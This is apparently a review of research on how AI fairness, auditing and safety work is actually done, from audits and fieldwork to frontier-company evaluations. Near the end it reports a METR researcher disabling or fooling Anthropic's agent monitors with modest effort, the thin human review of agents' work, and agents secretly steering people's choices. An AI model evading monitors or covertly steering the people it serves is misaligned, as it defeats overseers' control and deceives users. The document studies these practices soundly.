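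Some interviewees also reported benefits. One said that audits gave clients a single document describing their system and got them thinking about responsible AI. Others used the audit to introduce training or better record-keeping. These interviewees sell audit services, and the study did not check whether candidates were treated more fairly afterwards.

### Sharing the work with AI assistants

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a system meant to help auditors, in which one AI assistant suggests ways to make a chatbot fail, another flags possible failures and a third drafts the report. Seventy-one university students tried to find faults in a shopping chatbot in February 2026, in two 12-minute rounds, one with the assistants and one without.

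The average success rate rose from 4.0% without assistance to 14.2% with it. The students decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted round they could see a verdict from the second assistant. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in how they judged attempts. They also rated the severity of 43% of assisted exchanges as high or critical, compared with 14% of unassisted ones.

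Students had more left to do when AI helped them find faults than when it helped them write the faults up. They could use, edit or ignore the suggested attacks, and 21 of the 71 students used none of them. But they submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports in the assisted round. Professional auditors might be more careful, although they also have deadlines and many more reports to write.

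The researchers then interviewed four industry practitioners for about an hour each as they tried the system and looked through the students' results. All four evaluated AI in online retail, and three of the study's eight authors work at eBay. Their answers suggest what practitioners might want from such a system, but four people reacting to a prototype cannot show how companies now divide this work.

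The practitioners wanted to see what the auditors had tested and what had failed, and to repeat a successful attack after engineers had fixed the fault. They also wanted to check the assistants. One asked when the list of attacks was last updated, and another warned that AI-written attacks tend to resemble one another. One practitioner said the job was now to manage red-teaming agents, not necessarily to do the red teaming.

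Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts of an audit an AI assistant produced and what the human auditor accepted or changed. At the bank, this record would show the manager who decides on the launch whether the auditor had examined the loan assistant's answers or only approved a draft.

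## Studies that watched people work

Interviews capture what people have noticed, can remember and are willing to say. An engineer at a bank who always deletes odd-looking loan records might not mention it, because it no longer feels like a decision. Someone who misreads a chart will confidently describe it wrongly. If a colleague raises a worry in a meeting and the conversation moves on, everyone may have forgotten it a month later. A researcher who watches the work can catch all of these, but few companies let one in. Even then, people may behave differently when watched, and the company decides which rooms the observer can enter.

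### Six months inside a data science team

Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, report what Passi saw while working as a data scientist at a large American online commerce and media company. Passi applied for the job, passed the technical interviews and stayed from June to November 2017. Everyone knew about the research. Staff could refuse to take part, and the company could put some kinds of data off limits, but only the researchers analysed the material. Passi collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

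Business staff saw Passi as one of the data scientists and avoided criticising the team, making remarks such as "your team did its best". Passi had to remind them that they were in a research interview. Social desirability bias therefore affects observational studies too, especially when the researcher joins in the work.

One project tried to predict which customers would cancel a paid service. About 30% of the customers flagged by the better of two models canceled. A business analyst had expected 80% or 90%. The models hardly improved over the following weeks, but the data scientists became less disappointed in them. They argued that customers leave for reasons no dataset records, and they replaced yes-or-no predictions with a list ranked by risk. Their director said this change would "deemphasize the 30%".

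The change may have been made in good faith. If 5% of all customers cancel, a list on which 30% cancel is six times better than picking names at random. But the team had not decided in advance what score would count as failure, so it could change its standard after seeing the result.

The team then presented its results to two business analysts, who called them useful within minutes. During the hour-long meeting, people mentioned performance figures once and looked up no individual customers. The analysts relied on a list of the factors that most influenced the model, because it matched what they already believed. When one of them asked why an expected factor was missing from the top ten, the project manager replied that the business might already be handling it well enough that it no longer mattered. The list was thus taken as support for the model both where it matched expectations and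 where it didn't. The analysts agreed to a trial, which could have shown the model to be wrong. In an interview, they might well have said that they had reviewed the results and found them sensible.

### How a project came to answer a different question

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows another project, apparently from the same fieldwork, but uses different pseudonyms for the company and its staff. The two papers should therefore count as evidence from one company.

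The project belonged to a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit. It wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the meaning of quality changed as the work went on:

1. Staff agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. The task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes.
2. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the data scientists could not learn who had said yes to whom. Staff decided to use credit scores instead.
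3. The company had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500.
4. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that dealers usually wanted a score above 500. The task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below that line.

Each change solved a practical problem, but the last definition created a new one because many people fell in the 476–525 range, where nobody could tell which category they belonged in. According to Passi and Jackson, the data scientist eventually reached 76% accuracy by deleting everyone in that range from the data, which he admitted was imperfect.

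Such a deletion can make a model seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a model picks out 1,000 people as scoring above 500, and 300 of them come from the difficult range. If it is correct for 76% of the other 700 and half of the 300, it is correct for 532 + 150 = 682 people, or 68%. The company most needs to sort people near the cutoff correctly, but a manager who heard only "76%" would not know to ask about them.

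The team tried free public data, which did not help, and considered buying more from a credit bureau. The data scientist said he could not judge the paid data without buying it first, so they did not buy it. Two months later, the company halted the project. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to tell one low credit score from another. He no longer mentioned how hard it was to define a good lead, which was the problem the project had started with. Someone who had interviewed only him would have heard about the final problem as if it had been there from the start.

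The definitions also affected borrowers differently. Under the matching version, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the model would have copied the dealers' existing prejudices. Under the credit score version, people below 500 might never have reached a dealer, though dealers might have considered people unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. They also did not see the staff explicitly debate the ethics of the choice, which depended mainly on the available data, cost and business needs.

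If the bank's fairness specialist arrives after the engineers have trained the loan model, the specialist can compare its error rates for men and women, but may never learn that the engineers once considered predicting something else. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, proposes "ethnographic audit trails", which would record developers' practices as they build a model, for auditors to examine later. For the car loan project, this record could have included the deleted range and the reason for using 500.

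Observation also showed colleagues catching a mistake before it reached the data. The data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, assumed that they would not need this kind of loan, and proposed to "fix" the records. At a team meeting, his director told him not to, and the chief technology officer pointed out that people on good incomes can have debts or a past bankruptcy. If he had worked alone, he might have removed real applicants and remembered it only as cleaning the data.

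### Staff who thought the process did not apply to them

By the 2020s some companies had a formal process for catching such problems. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation that was introducing responsible AI processes for all its staff. They had planned to help improve the organisation's templates and checklists. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four working sessions in which a governance team member helped a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists, and spoke informally with two developers.

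The governance team provided much of what practitioners elsewhere had asked for, including training, step-by-step instructions and personal coaching, but data scientists still did the minimum. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another team completed its templates to show clients that it had complied, but this compliance was symbolic because the work was already done.

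Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings to which the governance team was invited, even though the team's presence should have encouraged people to raise it. When the researchers asked one data scientist directly, the data scientist said "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project" without stopping to consider the question. The answer might still have been right.

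Nahar and colleagues conjecture that news stories about race and gender had led staff to think that projects without data on race or gender carried no risk. Client deadlines are another possible explanation, since staff treated responsible AI as unimportant compared with them. The researchers observed one organisation for about 22 hours, could not record the meetings, and did not see everyday conversations between meetings. Staff may have discussed harms elsewhere, though the half-finished templates make this less likely.

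The researchers concluded that better forms would not help people who saw no reason to fill them in. They designed "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm caused by the reader's own system. In one example, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, and the employee who depends on it is eventually trapped for hours.

To produce the stories, a practitioner first describes the system. A language model lists people the system might affect, including some the practitioner would probably overlook, and writes a story for each combination of person and type of harm. It then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable. The software groups similar stories, samples from the smallest groups to find unusual ones, adds concrete detail and selects the two most severe.

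Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 practitioners. They advertised the study as one about model evaluation in general, because mentioning responsible AI would have attracted people who already cared about it. Each participant looked for harms in one of their own projects, first without any stories and then with either sticky stories or plainer ones of similar length. The plainer stories came from a single prompt to a language model.

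| Average per participant | Group given plain stories | Group given sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent before seeing stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed before seeing stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, first said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." After reading the sticky stories, the participant accepted that a model could work worse on code written by people who did not use English. Participants given plain stories tended to skim them, and one asked whether they could just copy and paste a scenario as the answer.

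The groups differed before they saw any stories, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants could also request more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five, so part of the extra time was reading. Participants in the sticky group still listed fewer than three harms each. Choosing stories for their severity may draw attention to dramatic accidents over small, common harms. In a separate check, the sticky stories were also less often relevant to the system than the plain ones (89% versus 98%).

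Two months later, the researchers sent 25 participants a follow-up survey, and nine answered. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody verified the changes they reported. The study is therefore good evidence that a vivid story can make people think longer about harm, but only weak evidence that it leads them to change a product.

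The researchers asked participants about their past projects as well as their opinions. They classified six of the 29 as "indifferent", meaning they called responsible AI important but described little work on it. A survey that asked only for opinions would have counted them as supporters.

### Misreading a chart with confidence

Some researchers give practitioners a task with known faults and watch to see whether they find the faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this with interpretability tools, software that shows which information most influences a model's predictions. They asked six data scientists what commonly went wrong in their work, then built these problems into an exercise for 11 others at a large technology company. The exercise used American census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000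 a year.

To create one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Companies often fill gaps with an average, but doing so mainly for high earners makes the model associate being exactly 38 with a high income. The tool's chart accurately showed this as a spike at 38, which was a clue that something was wrong with the data.

One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a further test, found that the result matched the chart, and gave the highest confidence rating.

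| Problem in the exercise | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| One type of federal job recorded under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 |

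The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, so these figures are generous. The last two problems were easier to spot because the questions nearly revealed them. Participants noticed the four faults hidden in the data in only 11 of 44 chances, even though each question named the affected part of the data. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. If an interviewer had asked them whether they could use the tool, most would presumably have said yes.

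Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important information appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to put it into use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

People may be less careful in an exercise with an unfamiliar dataset and no customers than in their own jobs, where a colleague might also question the spike. But several participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, and that reason would still apply at work.

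A later study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), had more encouraging results. Most of its ten practitioners successfully answered questions using a different tool, though some struggled with the ideas behind it, such as how common each outcome is before one looks at a particular case. The researchers recommend better tutorials. Kaur and colleagues had also handed out tutorials, but few of their participants could then explain what the charts showed, so the quality of a tutorial probably matters more than whether people get one.

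### Using fairness toolkits for the first time

In interviews, practitioners often ask for better fairness toolkits. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try two existing toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. All 11 had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Before the session, each built a model to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. They then spent an hour with the researchers, thinking aloud as they explored the toolkits.

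Of the nine participants who identified sex as sensitive information, seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information. None of the seven considered whether other data might reveal it. Suppose the bank deletes sex from its loan data but keeps a record of part-time work. If more women than men work part-time, a model that marks down part-time workers will still refuse more women. The fairness specialist also can't compare results for men and women once sex has been deleted. An interview might not reveal these problems, because the engineer could truthfully say that the team had thought about fairness and acted on it.

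The toolkits also influenced the question participants tried to answer, much as practical convenience changed the model's purpose in the car loan project. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories after noticing that the toolkits supported this better. The change could matter to pupils, because a school can use predicted grades to help the weakest first, while two categories don't show who is weakest within each. Only two of the 11 participants objected to choosing a problem to suit the software.

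Participants said they would want advice from teachers, lawyers or other experts, but when they wrote code, most copied it from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to work out how the choice of fairness measure or sensitive information would affect pupils. Interviews alone would have shown that participants wanted expert advice, but not that most of them copied code.

The setting explains some of this behaviour, since participants had about half an hour to learn two toolkits and could not consult a teacher. But one participant said that real work always has time limits too. In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The researchers recommend that toolkits warn users about common mistakes, such as deleting sensitive information. A warning might help the seven participants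 who made that mistake, but it would not give them time to choose a suitable measure.

### The public life of the AI safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed a different group, people who want to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The researchers studied this community's public life and did not watch anyone build or test a model inside a company. Many members work in the technology industry, but their forum posts do not show how their employers review products.

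The community grew from the early 2000s around the related ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). In 2022 it gained money and attention from the FTX Future Fund, a charity linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund closed when the exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued.

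Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. In their hypothetical example, a student reads about AI risk in a university group, chooses a career on the community's advice, joins a company that builds language models, and keeps up with research through the same forums. They think that people who share moral convictions are also deciding together what counts as knowledge about AI, and that their conclusions increasingly influence governments and the press.

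Most academic fields have shared values and career networks, and these do not make a community's findings wrong. It matters more whether people outside the network check its claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

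The researchers also had a point of view. Their study appeared in a journal's special issue whose contributors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, also challenged claims about robot rights and a utopia created by AI. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out rival groups, such as researchers focused on AI's present harms, which makes it hard to tell which habits are peculiar to this community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study in describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. A study of forums and prizes can show how ideas develop and spread, but measuring the effect of those ideas on policy would also require evidence from policymakers.

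In July 2026, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed stricter research standards for the field. It raises a similar concern to Ahmed and colleagues about how safety researchers establish what they know, though it is not presented as a reply to them. Navaie argues that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, whereas safety research must show what a system will not do even under pressure. This requires stronger evidence, because a high average score can hide rare but important failures.

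Navaie's code is meant to make researchers' safety claims easier for independent reviewers to inspect and challenge. It does not certify anything as safe. Its eight principles include independent verification and a careful account of uncertainty, and its four levels of disclosure let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details without hiding everything.

In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten published papers for five good practices. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainty and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its main claim. Navaie concludes that such checks cannot be common. However, the sample is small. If a quarter of all papers had such a check, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Navaie also coded the papers alone.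 A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own findings, so a fairer test would check several years later whether other researchers had tried to repeat the work.

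## What is known about practice inside frontier AI companies

Researchers have spent far more time with companies like the bank than with frontier AI companies, though one of the latter may well have supplied the language model behind the bank's loan assistant. Deng and colleagues list frontier companies among the priorities for future study. Their review would not include any fieldwork published since August 2025.

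Other evidence comes from interviews about the future of AI research, companies' surveys of their own staff, an outside evaluator with special access, and people who resigned or lost their jobs. Most of the people who produced it were trying to judge risks or predict progress, so they mention daily work only in passing.

### Interviews about the future

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could help develop better AI systems. They invited 182 people and held the 40- to 60-minute interviews in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

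All 11 interviewees with experience at frontier AI companies were research scientists. The study therefore has no accounts from the security staff, lawyers or executives at these companies, who would know more about how a company decides to release a model.

Most of the questions were about expectations. Of the 25 participants, 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers also asked whether companies would release models that could speed up research or keep them for their own use. Ten participants expected companies to keep them, four expected release, six thought it would depend on the circumstances, and five gave no clear answer. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use.)

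Participants who expected secrecy pointed out that releasing a model helps competitors and that serving customers uses computing power that could go to research. Those who expected release thought companies would need the revenue. Staff at frontier companies may know these pressures from experience, but their answers were predictions, not accounts of decisions they had seen.

Only one of the 14 main questions was directly about participants' current work. Interviewers asked whether participants and their colleagues talked regularly about AI automating research, and whether they were worried or excited. Every participant at a frontier company reported regular discussions, and several said managers encouraged them. One was impressed that "the leaders are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". Academics were more likely to say that the subject rarely came up or could harm a researcher's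 reputation.

This is useful evidence about what people at frontier companies feel able to discuss, but it does not show whether the discussions affect what the companies do. Although the interviewers had follow-up questions about whether colleagues treated the subject as a thought experiment or as serious planning, the paper gives examples of open conversation, not of resulting decisions. Staff at the bank could likewise discuss unfair loans every week without anyone having the power to delay a launch.

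The participants had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. The researchers found ten of them through referrals and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Participants could review their quotations before publication, which may have made them more willing to talk but also let them soften criticism. One researcher developed the codes alone. For the charts, the team classified participants' positions using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and some of the participants were from Anthropic.

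Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies on automating AI research, one with eight researchers and the other with five. Those studies also focused on forecasts and on what might slow progress.

### How a company used a survey of its own staff

A frontier company can question its own staff without negotiating access, but it may want to use their answers to support a claim about safety. In a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of the tests for this ability, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

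METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%.

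The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs into a decision about the model's risk level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, so an employee who did expect to see them had to contradict the survey's stated expectation.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company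 to correct this.

Following up only the answers that implied higher risk can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. If two employees misunderstand the question, and one overestimates the model while the other underestimates it, the company will find and correct only the overestimate. Some clients of New York's hiring auditors created a similar problem by looking for more data only after a bad result. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had read only summaries of the conversations.

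METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The survey was poor evidence for this conclusion, and METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also doubted that people could judge AI's effect on their own work accurately, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

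A later set of staff polls shows how easily such answers can mislead. In October 2026, Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which treated the polls as very loose evidence, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

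Both figures could be right because they measure different things. Suppose 55% of a project's time goes to writing code and 45% to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 55/12 + 45 ≈ 50% of its original time, so a researcher who feels 12 times faster while coding finishes the project only about twice as fast.

### An evaluator with inside access

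METR has seen more of these companies than most outsiders. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program.) METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes how the process worked:

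1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write out as they work.
2. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
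5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but could not veto it.

A company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. A company with embarrassing information would have had the most reason to leave, so this option could make the industry look safer than it is. But some companies might have refused to join without the option.

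The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR promised to disclose this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that several "interesting pieces of color" were removed without a note. Such details might matter little for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but a remark about how staff respond to warnings could matter a lot to a researcher studying actual practice.

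On its own initiative, METR left out some unflattering claims that it judged "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says that its work depends on good relationships with them, and that this affected how hard it objected to redactions. METR stands by its conclusions. Its openness about these choices helps readers interpret the report, but they still can't judge the omitted claims.

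In a separate exercise proposed by an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* says that the researcher, playing a misbehaving agent, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and planning. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. An interview could have established that Anthropic monitored its agents, but probably not how easily someone could get round the monitoring.

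METR's access and the companies' control over publication have varied between assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It was based only on an internal report dated August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR extensive internal data and then redacted much of it.

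| Assessment | Published | What METR examined | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, Anthropic's February risk report | May 2026 | The report, other internal documents and answers to questions | Veto or redact the review |
| Pilot with four companies | May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Withdraw silently, or withhold its own information |
| Misalignment, Anthropic's August risk report | October 2026 | The internal report only | Veto or redact the review |
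| Speed of research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact non-public information |

The November assessment most resembles fieldwork. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it from 12 August to 29 October. These staff interviewed Anthropic employees and studied records of test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

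Staff described to METR some concrete changes in their work. Brinsa reports that, according to one researcher, staff used to leave some ideas untested because each could take two days to program, but now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason for the company's faster progress. Staff disagreed about how much of that progress was due to AI, so a study that interviewed only one or two of them could have reached quite different conclusions.

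METR compared these accounts with the records. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent increase. The records helped METR rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, which the interviews alone could not have done.

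METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out how close to two and how uncertain that estimate was.

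METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the November estimate. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe where they mattered, but it said readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

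*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) adds that the assessment was originally meant to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but this check was dropped partway through. It could have shown whether the company's use of computing power matched its stated priorities.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A method that makes research faster at one company would probably help its competitors, and Anthropic's leaders have called for slower AI development. But the company also decides which evidence about itself is too sensitive to publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human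 control. Other experts might interpret the same evidence differently, which makes an evaluator's conclusion harder to accept on trust than an accountant's.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

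Passi, the observer in *Trust in Data Science*, could publish what colleagues said in meetings but could not name the company. METR often cannot publish what it learned at Anthropic, though it can name the company. Passi's arrangement reveals more about how people work, while METR's makes it possible to compare a particular company's promises with its records.

### Staff who speak publicly

In autumn 2026, several staff at frontier AI companies criticised their employers under their own names. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his criticism. Their support is notable because they had more to lose by speaking than someone who had already left, but they were a small part of a large company.

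In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), researchers share Coxon's worry about the pace of development. They say that AI companies are too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. Fairness specialists and red teamers at other firms have said similar things about deadlines. But a general complaint that safety is falling behind does not show which test a company skipped or which warning it ignored.

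In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The Associated Press reported that month that Korbak had been told the problem was the way he communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

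Both sides agree that the company dismissed three safety researchers and said it did so because of how they handled sensitive information. The public can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. They may have broken a rule, and that rule may also have made it harder to warn an evaluator.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals could affect later research. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an approved evaluator would have even more reason to decline an interview with an academic. METR's assessments also depend on staff being willing to explain what internal records mean.

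Staff who speak publicly name their company, so other staff can confirm or dispute what they say and the company can reply. Readers of Field and colleagues' study don't know which frontier company a participant worked for, so they can't compare what the participant said with that company's policies. But the interviewers asked everyone broadly the same questions, whereas staff who speak publicly choose their own subject, usually during a conflict. Satisfied employees have less reason to publish an account of an ordinary safety review.

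Some of the frontier researchers interviewed in 2025 praised their leaders for discussing the dangers of AI, while critics in 2026 accused companies of failing to act on those dangers. Both accounts can be true. Leaders may encourage discussion of a risk and still decide to continue, and the people who agreed to an interview may have worked at different companies from those who later resigned.

Elite researchers at these companies have much more bargaining power than the fairness specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed. Curi reports that the most sought-after receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and often criticise company strategy online. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to work more closely with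 state lawmakers on regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed debate, but that its policy positions ultimately reflected what it was seeing in its own technology.

This influence concerns donations and legislation, so it isn't evidence that a less famous employee who finds a fault in a model can delay its release. Journalists most easily notice the researchers with the most power to resist, so news coverage may mislead readers about what most safety staff can do.

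### When AI agents do more of the research

Even a researcher with full access to a frontier company's staff would now miss much of the work, because AI does it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic uses ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI agents completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised, corrected and approved the work.

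Pistillo and colleagues collected other figures the companies had published. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, and by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's main codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such measures can reward quantity over quality. For example, an agent may spend a day on work that a person would have known not to start.

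In a 2025 interview, a professor told Field and colleagues that people would become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies would try to remove them. This prediction already seems to be coming true. Anthropic has since reported that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. A company with competitors has an obvious reason to reduce that delay.

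People also see little of what the agents do. Anthropic's AI-based monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand. After AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records, people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these figures that the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, which means people review roughly one in every one to two million.

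These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and people may see agents' work in other ways, such as when they approve code. The 50 records are chosen because they look suspicious, so they should be more informative than a random sample. But a reviewer at Anthropic could describe every record they had read and still know very little about the agents' work as a whole.

People may approve work without understanding it. Pistillo and colleagues quote a frontier company's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also cite an experiment in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They do not say how often people would have chosen it without an agent, so the figure does not show how much the agents influenced people's choices. If the agents did influence them, participants might still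 have sincerely told an interviewer that the decision was their own.

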